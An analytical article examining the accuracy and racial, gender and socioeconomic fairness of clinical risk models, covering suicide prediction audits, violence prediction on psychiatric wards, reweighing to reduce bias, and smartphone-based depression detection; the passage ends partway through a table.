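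Coley's team built two models, a penalised logistic regression and a random forest. The first is the method the VA used to choose its 61 variables. The second averages many decision trees and can detect how predictors combine, for example if a past suicide attempt matters more in one group than in another. The predictors included race, ethnicity, age, sex, insurance, diagnoses, prescriptions, past attempts, earlier visits and PHQ-9 answers, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021). The team had expected the random forest to be more accurate across racial groups, but it wasn't.

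| Patients | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, regression | AUC, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

With the threshold at the 90th percentile of risk, the regression flagged 62.2% of the visits that preceded a suicide for White patients, 27.5% for patients with no recorded race and 10.0% for Black patients. The random forest flagged 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%, respectively.

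The AUC for Black patients was only a little lower than for White patients, but the sensitivity was six times lower. This can happen because the AUC compares Black patients only with one another, whereas sensitivity depends on a threshold shared by all patients. The recorded suicide rate after Black patients' visits was about a fifth of the rate for White patients, so a model that uses race as a predictor will tend to give Black patients lower scores. A Black patient can then be at higher risk than nearly all other Black patients and still score below the threshold. American Indian and Alaska Native patients faced a different problem, because the regression ranked their risk only slightly better than chance.

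### How many deaths the percentages rest on

The counts in the table cover both halves of the data, so the test half contained only about 30 of the Black patients' 65 visits. The published sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% match three and two correctly flagged visits out of 30. The whole study had about four visits for each death. If that ratio held for Black patients, the 30 visits came from seven or eight people.

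The confidence interval for the 10.0% runs from 0% to 23%, far below the interval of 59% to 65% for White patients. Chance therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the interval for the regression's AUC runs from 0.51 to 0.69, so its performance could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to mediocre.

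More data would help, but a very large amount is needed. If a model's true sensitivity is 50%, a test with 30 independent cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and one with 200 cases about 7. To get 200 such visits by Black patients into the test half, the researchers would have needed more than 90 million visits in total. Audits of suicide attempts are easier because attempts are more common. Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, studied 130,028 young people in Philadelphia, of whom 200 Black and 261 White patients made a first attempt within a year of screening.

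The audit's strongest evidence of a disparity is for patients with no recorded race. They had the highest suicide rate of any group, and the interval for their sensitivity, based on 313 visits, is fairly narrow, from 21% to 35%. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrust the health system or have so little access to care that nobody has recorded their race.

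### Possible causes

The small number of deaths affects training as well as testing. Black patients' visits made up 2% of the cases and White patients' visits 68%, so the fitted weights mostly reflect what precedes suicide among White patients. Reweighting the training data can make a small group's cases count for more, but it doesn't add any cases.

Unequal access to care is another possible explanation. The models use diagnoses, prescriptions and visits to predict suicide, and a patient who could not afford treatment has fewer of all three. Clinicians' biases can also make them less likely to diagnose or treat patients from some groups. In either case, the record of a patient at risk of suicide can look like a healthy person's.

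Officials may also misrecord deaths. If they rule a suicide accidental, a correct flag counts as a false alarm and the group's recorded suicide rate falls. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) cites recent work that found low rates of such errors. But a review, *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, describes an analysis of death reports from 37 states in which modelling them separately by race made it easier to identify suicides among Black people. That suggests the errors are more common in some groups than in others. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist on Coley's team, told Psychiatric News that "we cannot say exactly which reason is responsible".

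Shortreed and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the audit, provide a partial test. They used almost exactly the same specialist visits but predicted suicide attempts as well as deaths. Within 90 days, an attempt followed 0.52% of Black patients' visits and 0.71% of White patients' visits. With this more common outcome, the AUC of their simplest model ranged only from 0.830 to 0.861 across the known racial and ethnic groups. Suicide deaths among Black and American Indian patients were still too few to calculate confidence intervals for the models that predicted them.

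This is good evidence that the shortage of deaths accounts for much of the AUC gap. It does not rule out unequal access to care as a cause, because an attempt enters the record only if the patient is treated for it. If a person avoids clinics, the records will lack both their attempts and the information used to predict them.

Sensitivity can differ between racial groups even when the AUC is similar. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports on a study of 1.4 million visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, where the AUC was 0.85 and varied little by race. At 95% specificity, sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian or Alaska Native patients to 48% for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, though the two confidence intervals just overlap. American Indian and Alaska Native patients also had the highest rate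 of attempts, so a low base rate cannot explain the model's low sensitivity for them.

### A separate threshold for each group

A clinic could respond by lowering the threshold for the group whose cases the model misses. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 patients, of whom 50 in group A and 10 in group B will attempt suicide. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the audit's results for White and Black patients.

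| | Group A | Group B, shared threshold | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attempt suicide | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 970 | 198 | 1,194 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |

The lower threshold identifies four more people in group B who will attempt suicide, which makes sensitivity equal in the two groups. It also flags 996 more people who will not, or 249 for each extra case. Attempts are rare in group B, so almost no one just below the old threshold will make one. For people in group B who will not attempt suicide, the chance of a false alarm rises from 2% to 12%, compared with 10% in group A. The gap in predictive value between the groups also grows.

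A thousand extra phone calls to find four people may be worthwhile, but if staff can make only 1,200 calls, they would have to take the extra thousand from group A, where a call is far more likely to reach someone in danger. The trade-off looks much worse for more coercive responses. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, summarising the audit, warns that separate thresholds may expose low-risk people in these groups to unnecessary and intrusive interventions. Shortreed and colleagues give the example of police "wellness" checks, which may be more dangerous for some groups than others.

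Separate thresholds also work only if the model ranks people well within each group. In the audit, the AUC for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was 0.60. At that level, reaching 60% sensitivity would mean flagging about 46% of the group, assuming the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width. The clinic would also have to choose the threshold using very few cases. With only 30 visits that count as cases, a threshold meant to give 60% sensitivity could easily give 45% or 75%.

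### Race as a predictor

Including race in a model can act like raising the threshold for one group. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) show this in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, using 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. They trained two neural networks to predict whether staff would admit a patient, based on age, vital signs, the main complaint and similar facts. The only difference was that one network received the patient's race.

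With race included, sensitivity for Black patients fell from 0.535 to 0.432 and specificity rose from 0.886 to 0.929. Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test data, that means about 735 more missed admissions and 774 fewer false alarms. Sensitivity also fell by about 10 percentage points for Hispanic patients but rose slightly for White patients. The overall AUC barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.839, so these differences would not be visible from that figure alone.

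The network was reproducing a pattern in its labels, which showed that staff had admitted 43% of White patients and 29% of Black patients. The lower scores are accurate if Black patients at this hospital were less seriously ill in ways that the other predictors do not capture. But if staff sent home Black patients whom they would have admitted had they been White, the network has learned to do the same. Researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, because the label is a human decision. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more useful for auditing a model than as a predictor. Their argument applies less directly to suicide, since a death is not a clinician's decision, although misrecorded deaths raise a similar concern.

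The argument for including race comes from decision theory. Suppose a follow-up call is worth making when a patient's risk is above 1%. Two patients from different racial groups have identical records, but patients with that record have a 0.6% risk in one group and a 1.4% risk in the other. A model without race gives both patients the same score, so the clinic either makes a needless call or misses someone who should get one. A model with race can get both decisions right if the difference in risk is real and not a product of faulty records.

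Anderson and colleagues describe earlier work by Coots and colleagues that compares models with and without race on calibration, the decisions they lead to, and net benefit, which is the gain from correct flags minus the harm from false ones. The difference between the models tends to look smaller when measured by net benefit, because adding race changes the decision mainly for patients whose risk is close to the threshold, and for them acting and not acting are worth about the same. This fits Anderson and colleagues' result for the urinary infection calculator, where removing race did not significantly change expected outcomes. As a compromise, the calculator's 2020 version kept race but displayed an alert whenever race decided the recommendation.

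Results from other medical models suggest that race often adds little accuracy. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, adding race and ethnicity improved neither the AUC nor calibration. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* found that including race gave the smallest AUC gap between groups, but the overall AUC stayed the same and the AUC for Black patients, the highest of any group, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Letting predictors have different weights in each group, or fitting a separate model for each, lowered every group's AUC, with larger drops for minority groups. Small groups probably have too few cases to support their own models.

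Coley's models included race, and removing it might have raised their sensitivity for Black patients but also caused more false alarms. Developers can check this by fitting a model with and without race and reporting each group's errors, as Licoppe and colleagues did.

### Tests in American Indian communities

The audit's lowest AUC was for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but it was based on 21 visits. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models on adults at a facility in the Southwest run by the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to tribal communities. The records of suicide deaths came from the White Mountain Apache Tribe's own surveillance system. The tribe approved the study through its council and health board, but the researchers did not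 seek consent from individual patients.

Haroz and colleagues expected both models to lose accuracy. One, from Vanderbilt University, had an AUC of 0.68 for suicide attempts within 90 days. The other, from the Mental Health Research Network, which also funded Coley's audit, had an AUC of 0.81. Its AUC for suicide deaths was 0.86, but there were only 37 deaths. The Vanderbilt model relied heavily on counts of billing and administrative codes, which vary with a hospital's coding practices. Body mass index was its third most important predictor at Vanderbilt but ranked 810th in Haroz's data. The network's model used fewer predictors, which its developers had chosen from known risk factors. Both models gave badly calibrated probabilities until the researchers adjusted them to local data.

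Haroz and colleagues conclude that the network's model performed better than the facility's existing screening, which had an AUC of 0.66. But screening has a single threshold, and it was at least as precise as the model at the same sensitivity, about 37%. With screening, staff would have had to assess 39 visits for each one that preceded an attempt, compared with 50 with the model. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to find more people, while screening missed every patient who died.

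*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (2026) compared a model trained on an Indian Health Service facility's own records with a short questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. It covers 26,896 emergency visits to the facility, 102 of which were followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days.

| Method | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
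|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 18% | 2.2% |
| Model, top 5% of scores | 43% | 3.5% |
| Model, top 25% of scores | 78% | 1.2% |
| Questionnaire or model's top 5% | 48% | 2.7% |
| Questionnaire and model's top 5% | 13% | 5.0% |

Moving the model's threshold from the top 5% to the top 25% finds about 36 more of the 102 cases but adds roughly 5,500 false alarms, or about 150 for each extra case. The model seems much better than the questionnaire, though the comparison favours it because its predictors include earlier questionnaire results. The facility had a questionnaire result for only 63% of emergency visits, so a model that runs on every record can serve as a backup for patients whom nobody asked.

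These results suggest that suicide models can work for American Indian patients. However, they come from the Southwest, where nearly all the patients studied were American Indian and many used the same facility for most of their care. A health system where American Indian patients make up 1% of visits may have much less information about each of them.

### Moving a model to another hospital

A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with race. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied the network's models to 755,322 visits at a Massachusetts health system, about 85% of them by White patients. The AUC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in specialist mental health care, far below what Haroz and colleagues found in an Apache community. Models trained on the Massachusetts data reached 0.76 and 0.92,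 but those figures are probably inflated because Josselyn and colleagues split the data by visit instead of by patient, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

They also report that sensitivity was much lower for Black patients than for White patients, and zero in some tests. They call this unfair treatment and say it agrees with earlier research. But the test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt in primary care and twelve in mental health care, too few to confirm or contradict Coley's audit.

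A finding of little disparity needs the same scrutiny. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* tested the Vanderbilt model on 77,973 patients and found that it performed similarly across demographic groups. Yet staff would have had to screen 373 White patients to find one who would attempt suicide, compared with 176 Black patients, so a flag was about twice as likely to be right for a Black patient. Only 85 patients in that study attempted suicide. Counting other outcomes as well as attempts gives researchers more cases to compare. In *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, Huang, Goodin and colleagues (2026) studied Florida patients who had post-traumatic stress disorder and took opioids. They counted hospital-recorded suicidal thoughts as well as attempts and deaths, and 709 of the 5,578 patients in their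 first cohort had at least one of these outcomes. But a model that predicts suicidal thoughts equally well in every group may still predict deaths better in some groups than in others.

Comparing patients by race alone can also hide disparities. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* used records of 1.2 million outpatients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and found limited evidence of disparities by race alone. When the researchers divided patients by both race and gender, the model was more accurate for White men than for White or Hispanic women, and its flags were more often correct for Black men than for Black women. Each further division leaves fewer cases in every group, so most hospitals cannot run an audit this detailed, and for suicide deaths it may be that none can.

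## Predicting violence on psychiatric wards

Staff on psychiatric wards try to predict which patients will become violent, often within the next day. Nurses usually do this with a short checklist, and newer models calculate a risk from the patient's record or the text of clinical notes. *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 35 sites worldwide in which 14% to 20% of patients committed at least one violent act during their stay.

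A flagged veteran gets a phone call and can decline the help offered. On a ward, staff can respond to a high score by talking to the patient or watching them more closely, but they can also lock the patient alone in a room (seclusion), hold or strap them down (restraint), or sedate them by force. Many of these patients are in hospital against their will and cannot simply refuse. Carboni (2024) notes in *Broken glass in the clinic* that decisions in acute psychiatry can authorise violent disciplinary measures and directly affect patients' freedom.

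This changes how accurate a flag has to be. Suppose a needless phone call does a thousandth as much harm as a successful one does good. Calling is then worthwhile if about one flag in a thousand is right. If needless seclusion does half as much harm as the assault that seclusion would prevent, at least one flag in three has to be right. The required accuracy is higher still if seclusion sometimes fails or harms the patients who would have been violent. False alarms are also harder to notice on a ward, because a secluded patient who stays calm cannot show that they would have stayed calm anyway.

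### How nurses rate risk

Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) examined human judgement by comparing staff ratings with the violent incidents that followed. They used the records of 7,424 patients, who had 12,650 acute stays at a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), nurses rated each patient's risk for the next 24 hours with the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), a checklist of signs such as irritability, impulsivity and unwillingness to follow directions.

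The ratings matched what happened in 76% of cases, and most of these were low ratings followed by no violence. Accuracy was much lower for Black patients, patients brought in by police, and patients in supported or unstable housing.

Dharma and colleagues then looked at patients whom staff rated high risk but who did not become violent. Men were more likely than women to be in this group, and Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were more likely than White patients. When the researchers adjusted for all the variables together, the differences by race and gender shrank, and some were no longer statistically significant. Patients brought in by police were still 2.14 times as likely to be in the group as those who came by themselves (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). Patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders were about three times as likely to be in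 it as patients with depression or anxiety.

A higher rate of false alarms does not prove that nurses were biased. Chouldechova showed for reoffending scores that it can also arise when one group has a higher base rate, and patients who arrive with police may have a higher base rate of violence. A high rating may also have led staff to step in and prevent an incident, in which case a correct rating would count as a false alarm. Dharma and colleagues call these ratings "potentially biased", and the data do not support a much stronger claim.

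### What adjusting for police admission can hide

The adjusted result doesn't show that race hardly matters, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose police bring in 40% of Black patients and 20% of White patients, and nurses wrongly rate 30% of police admissions and 14% of other admissions as high risk, regardless of race. Black patients would then be wrongly rated high risk more often overall, because police bring in a larger share of them.

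| | 1,000 Black patients | 1,000 White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Brought in by police | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly rated high risk (30%) | 120 | 60 |
| Admitted in other ways | 600 | 800 |
| Wrongly rated high risk (14%) | 84 | 112 |
| All wrongly rated high risk | 204 | 172 |

Black patients are 19% more likely than White patients to be wrongly rated. The difference is zero after adjustment for police admission, which compares Black and White patients who arrived in the same way. Both figures are correct. The unadjusted figure shows whether Black patients bear more of the mistakes, and the adjusted one is a test of whether nurses treat similar arrivals differently.

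Whether the adjusted or unadjusted figure matters more depends on why the police were involved. If police are quicker to detain Black people than White people who behave the same way, police admission is one way race affects the rating, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect being studied. If police involvement reflects only how dangerous the person was, adjusting for it is reasonable. The hospital's ratings and incident reports cannot show which is true, because they begin after the patient arrives.

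Adjusting for a diagnosis can also hide clinicians' bias if they apply that diagnosis unequally. *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found racial disparities in diagnoses of mania, and mania distinguishes bipolar disorder from depression. Dharma and colleagues describe police admission, housing and severe illness as the main drivers of the inequities that minority patients face, and they are concerned that clinicians use police involvement as a cue.

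### How staff decisions get into the labels

A model could be built without data on how patients arrived, but its labels would still come from incident reports written by ward staff. At the two Dutch hospitals that Menger and colleagues studied, staff involved in an incident have to report it. The researchers counted verbal threats as well as physical attacks, regardless of severity, so a patient's label can depend on whether a nurse thinks a remark was threatening enough to report. Menger and colleagues acknowledge that reporting may differ between wards and that they could not measure by how much. If staff watch some patients more closely, or find them more frightening, those patients will have more incidents on record for the same behaviour.

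Intervention changes the outcomes that a model learns from. Suppose staff rate 100 patients as high risk, and 30 of them would attack someone if left alone. Staff intervene and prevent 20 of the attacks. The records show 10 incidents and 90 apparent false alarms, although only 70 were false alarms. A model trained on these records will underestimate how dangerous such patients are without intervention. The opposite error can occur when a patient who would have calmed down hits out while being restrained, and staff record it as violence.

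Some models predict coercion directly. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* describes a Dutch model that identified just over half of compulsory care cases 60 days before they began, with a positive predictive value of 91%. The model is meant to find patients early enough to prevent compulsory care. But compulsory care, like the Boston hospital admissions, is a staff decision, and the model may repeat the biases in those decisions. If a flag makes a clinician readier to start the procedure, it also makes the prediction more likely to come true. Violence prediction has the opposite problem, because a correct flag looks wrong when staff successfully intervene.

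### Models that read clinical notes

Menger and colleagues built their models from the notes that psychiatrists and nurses wrote between four weeks before admission and the end of the first day. One algorithm turned each patient's notes into a list of numbers that reflected word order and context, and a second separated patients who later had an incident from those who did not. The models predicted any violent incident from the second day to the end of the fourth week, a much longer window than the nurses' 24 hours. The researchers trained one model at a university hospital in Utrecht and another at a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area, then tested each at the other hospital.

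| Where tested | Where trained | AUC | Patients' stays flagged | Flags that were right | Violent stays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 285 | 34% | 67% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 242 | 34% | 66% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.722 | 289 | 25% | 75% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.643 | 246 | 13% | 87% |

At the site where it was developed, each model was correct in about one of every three flags. That rate is hundreds of times higher than the veterans' suicide score's rate for deaths within a month, but it only just meets the standard in the seclusion example. The Utrecht model does not meet that standard in Rotterdam, where flagging patients at random would have been correct about 8% of the time. A low score was also weak evidence that a patient would not be violent. In Utrecht, 6.6% of unflagged stays involved violence, compared with 9.1% of all stays.

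These results are still respectable compared with the alternatives. Menger and colleagues cite a study in which trained psychiatrists had an AUC of 0.70 and trainees 0.52, and a review in which the four most common instruments had a median of 0.72. These figures come from different patients, so they show only that the models performed in the same range. *Machine Learning for Violence Risk Assessment Using Dutch Clinical Notes* also reports that its best models performed about as well as the questionnaire in use. The main advantage of using a model is that it takes no nursing time.

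The words most closely associated with violence included "aggressive", "angry" and "threatening", but also "emergency medication" in Utrecht and "seclusion room" in Rotterdam. "Status voluntary" was associated with less violence. Menger and colleagues found these words in a separate analysis, so the models may not have relied on them. But if they did, a patient whom staff had sedated or secluded once, rightly or wrongly, would be more likely to get a high score afterwards. Menger and colleagues see the method's use of clinicians' judgement as a strength, but the method can also pick up clinicians' prejudices. The researchers could not test for ethnic bias because their only demographic data were sex and year of birth.

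Much of the wider research is worse. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a review of 38 studies, found AUCs from 0.50 to 0.98. It rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias, meaning their methods had flaws that could distort the results. Only three studies had tested a model on outside data.

### A daily forecast in Ontario

A newer tool called PRIME predicts every 24 hours whether staff will log an adverse event for a patient in the next day. Adverse events include self-harm and suicide attempts as well as aggression. PRIME is a neural network that uses up to a week of the patient's data, including diagnoses, medication, sleep, vital signs and past incidents. Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, trained it on records from Waypoint, a psychiatric hospital in Ontario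 with high-security forensic and ordinary wards.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested PRIME on 900 patients in 2024. Their paper gives its overall AUC as 0.83 in one place and 0.81 in another, compared with 0.61 for DASA on the same patients. DASA was at a disadvantage because it is meant to predict aggression and the test also counted self-harm. PRIME's sensitivity was about 30%. The researchers describe its calibration as strong, citing a Brier score of 0.036, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. But staff logged only 2,106 events in 48,313 daily records, so predicting a 4.4% risk for every patient every day would have scored about 0.042.

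PRIME relies heavily on a patient's past. Length of stay and previous incidents were among its most influential clinical predictors, and for patients with no earlier incidents its AUC was only 0.62. When it makes forecasts, it also uses its prediction for one day as an input for the next, so a false alarm on Monday can raise a patient's score on Tuesday. Relying on the past may well improve accuracy, since violence tends to recur, but it also makes it harder for patients once considered violent to get a lower score.

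| Patients in the 2024 test | Number | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 570 | 0.84 | 38% |
| Black | 73 | 0.69 | 16% |
| First Nations | 19 | 0.80 | 16% |

PRIME therefore missed 84% of the events involving Black patients and 62% of those involving White patients. In Toronto, the racial gap was in high risk ratings that were not followed by violence. Here it is in missed events, some of which will have been self-harm. A Black patient could be worse off under both kinds of error, wrongly restrained after a nurse's high rating and left without help after a low score from PRIME. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not report false positive rates by race, so their results don't show whether PRIME also raises more false alarms about Black patients.

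Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the small number of Black and First Nations patients in the data. That is plausible but incomplete, because the group with the highest AUC, 0.87, had only 32 patients. Results for small groups are erratic and can be too high or too low. Staff may also step in earlier with some patients, so that the incidents which still occur are the ones nobody foresaw. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave a proper assessment of equity, and methods for reducing the gaps, to future work. They also plan to pilot PRIME on live wards as a yes-or-no flag. An equity assessment done after the pilot will have to use incidents that the flags have already influenced.

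### What nurses did with a score

*The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise* (Egher, Carboni and Wehrens, 2025) describes a pilot of a violence-prediction algorithm that Carboni observed from July to October 2022 in two acute clinics at a Dutch psychiatric hospital. The hospital had developed the algorithm itself, using notes and incident reports from 2017 to 2019. Each day the algorithm searched the current notes for words associated with violence and gave every patient a score between 0 and 1. Management hoped it would eventually replace the checklists, which nurses found a burden. The nurses did not object at first.

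One clinic sent the scores only to the psychiatrist and the coordinator, for fear that they would become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The other sent all staff a spreadsheet that ranked the patients by risk. Some nurses tried to guess how their own notes had affected a score. But staff kept the scores out of handovers and discussions of treatment, so the pilot provides little evidence of what happens when a ward acts on them.

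The nurses judged danger by learning what was normal for each patient and asking what had upset them, and they sometimes let an episode pass. A raised voice might be a warning sign in one patient and a symptom of low blood sugar in another. Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues (2024), in *Doubt or punish*, call this an attitude of doubt, which also shaped how nurses filled in their checklist scores. The algorithm was meant to flag patients before nurses noticed any warning signs. Carboni and colleagues argue that acting on such a flag leads to punitive treatment, which the nurses refused to take part in, and that hospitals can hardly adopt this kind of prediction without such treatment.

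They are right that a score without a reason gives a nurse little to work with. A nurse who knows that a patient has low blood sugar can offer food, but can't tell from a score of 0.8 what to offer. Still, the conclusion is too sweeping for a pilot in which staff largely set the scores aside. Staff could also respond to an early warning by talking with the patient or offering a quieter room. Menger and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wards that adopted a risk checklist had fewer violent incidents, though they add that other research found more modest benefits. Nurses' doubt isn't a complete safeguard either. In Toronto, nurses seem to have been less doubtful when police had brought the patient in, although Canadian and Dutch wards may differ. Egher and colleagues mention that staff shortages forced the Dutch clinics to bring in inexperienced temporary nurses every day. These nurses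 know the patients least and would have the most reason to trust a score.

Patients had almost no say in any of these projects. Ethics committees allowed both Menger's and Dolatabadi's teams to use records without asking the patients, because the data already existed. That is common in research on old records, and Menger's team did present its method to a focus group that included patient representatives. The group liked it, and the team changed nothing as a result. In the live pilot, the scores were for people on the ward that day, but Egher and colleagues describe no arrangement for telling patients about their scores or letting them object, for example by explaining that they had been shouting because they were hungry.

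### Correcting a model by reweighing

Developers can try to remove a bias from the training data before they fit a model. Mosteiro and colleagues tried this at the Utrecht department that supplied Menger's first set of notes. Their model used data from the first 14 days of a stay to predict whether staff would give the patient benzodiazepines later in the stay. These drugs treat anxiety and insomnia but are addictive at high doses. A hospital could use the model to spot patients at risk of taking them for too long. The data covered 3,192 stays, 1,724 by men and 1,468 by women.

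The researchers measured bias with the disparate impact ratio, which is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favourable prediction divided by the share of the advantaged group that does. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, which is demographic parity. With men as the advantaged group, the ratio was 0.793 for a logistic regression and 0.796 for a random forest, so women got the favourable prediction about four-fifths as often as men.

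Reweighing, a method Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, keeps every record but makes some count for more when the model is fitted. Patients of the same gender with the same outcome form a group and share a weight, which is the number of people the group would contain if gender and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number it does contain. For example, if staff later gave benzodiazepines to 50 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women, or 60% overall, the expected number would be 60 for each gender. Each man who received them would get a weight of 60/50, or 1.2, and each woman who received them would get 60/70, or about 0.86.

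| | Actual number | Number if gender made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men given the drug | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Men not given it | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Women given the drug | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |
| Women not given it | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |

After weighting, 60% of each gender count as having received the drug, so gender is less useful to the model for prediction. The model's predictions can still differ between genders if other variables, such as diagnosis or earlier doses, vary with gender.

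In Utrecht, reweighing removed part of the gap, raising the ratio from 0.793 to 0.869 for the logistic regression and from 0.796 to 0.830 for the random forest. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, barely changed, going from 0.834 to 0.830 for the logistic regression and from 0.843 to 0.847 for the random forest. A second method, which penalises the model during fitting for relying on gender, reached a ratio of 0.886, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.793.

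It is less clear whether reweighing made the model fairer. Mosteiro and colleagues never say which prediction they count as favourable, and with benzodiazepines it could be either, since the drugs relieve distress but also cause dependence. They argue that gender should play no clinical role in prescribing. But the model predicts what staff will prescribe, whether or not they should. If staff overprescribe to one gender, a model meant to catch long-term use needs to predict that accurately, and reweighing pushes it to underestimate the difference. Reweighing makes more sense for a tool that recommends treatment.

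A violence model would be harder to correct in this way. The hospital would need to record ethnicity, which Menger's data lacked. Reweighing would also give each ethnic group the same weighted rate of recorded violence, but nobody knows the true rates, because some incidents went unreported and staff prevented or provoked others. To estimate those rates, a hospital would at least have to log the time and reason for each seclusion, restraint and forced sedation, so that researchers could distinguish patients who stayed calm from those whom staff had stopped.

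## Inferring depression from smartphone behaviour

Digital phenotyping infers a person's mental state from their smartphone data. A nurse on a ward can check a patient's score against what the patient is doing, but with digital phenotyping there is usually no clinician present to see whether someone stayed at home because of low mood or the weather.

### From sensor to score

Smartphone tools infer a behaviour from phone data, then a condition from the behaviour. D'Alfonso, Coghlan and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Dimensions of Digital Phenotyping Within the Context of Mental Healthcare*, give the example of a patient who normally stops using their phone by midnight and then starts using it in the small hours. The likely explanation is poor sleep, which is common in depression, but the patient may be watching a football tournament held in another time zone. A clinician can ask the patient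 about the change, but an automated model makes both inferences at once without checking with anyone.

To build such a model, developers turn raw readings into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour over several days. Location readings give the number of places visited, the hours spent at home, how evenly the person divides their time between places (location entropy) and how closely their movements repeat every 24 hours (circadian movement). Screen unlocks show how much someone uses the phone at different times of day. They also give a rough estimate of sleep, since a long overnight gap between unlocks probably means the person was asleep, though they may have been lying awake.

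The developers then train the model to match these features to a label, usually a questionnaire score rather than a diagnosis.

### A test on 650 people

In early studies of small groups of similar people, models using smartphone data predicted depression about as accurately as general practitioners. In larger and more varied samples, they did only slightly better than chance. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*.

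The data came from 650 American adults who had a study app on their phones for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021. The app logged location every five minutes and recorded each screen unlock. Every third week, participants filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about death and self-harm, and a score of 10 or more counted as depression. The original researchers had deliberately recruited people with symptoms, so 46% of the scores reached that threshold. All participants had Android phones, about three-quarters were women, 82% were White and 62% had a job.

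Adler and colleagues summarised each participant's behaviour over the two weeks before each questionnaire, which gave six samples per person and 3,900 in all. They trained a random forest on 80% of the participants, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The model received only behavioural data, not age, sex, race or income, and its AUC was 0.55.

A score that weak is almost useless for screening. If the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 20% of healthy people would flag only about 25% of depressed people. In a clinic where 5% of people are depressed, only about 6% of those flagged would be depressed. In *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, the US National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the research, describes the model as "only moderately accurate",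 which overstates its accuracy.

### Whom the model ranked too low

A model can rank people well within each group and still rank them badly across groups. Suppose it scores every depressed young person above every healthy young person, and does the same for older people, but gives all the young people higher scores than all the older ones. The AUC within each age group is a perfect 1, but the model wrongly scores every depressed older person below every healthy young person. If the groups are the same size and equally often depressed, these make up a quarter of all pairs of one depressed and one healthy person, so the overall AUC is 0.75.

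Adler and colleagues therefore measured, for each group, how often the model ranked a depressed member above a healthy person from outside the group, and how often it ranked a healthy member below a depressed person from outside. Random guessing would give 50% on both.

| Depressed people ranked too low | Ranked above a healthy outsider | Healthy people ranked too high | Ranked below a depressed outsider |
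|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 43% | Unemployed | 38% |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 45% | Family income under $20,000 | 42% |
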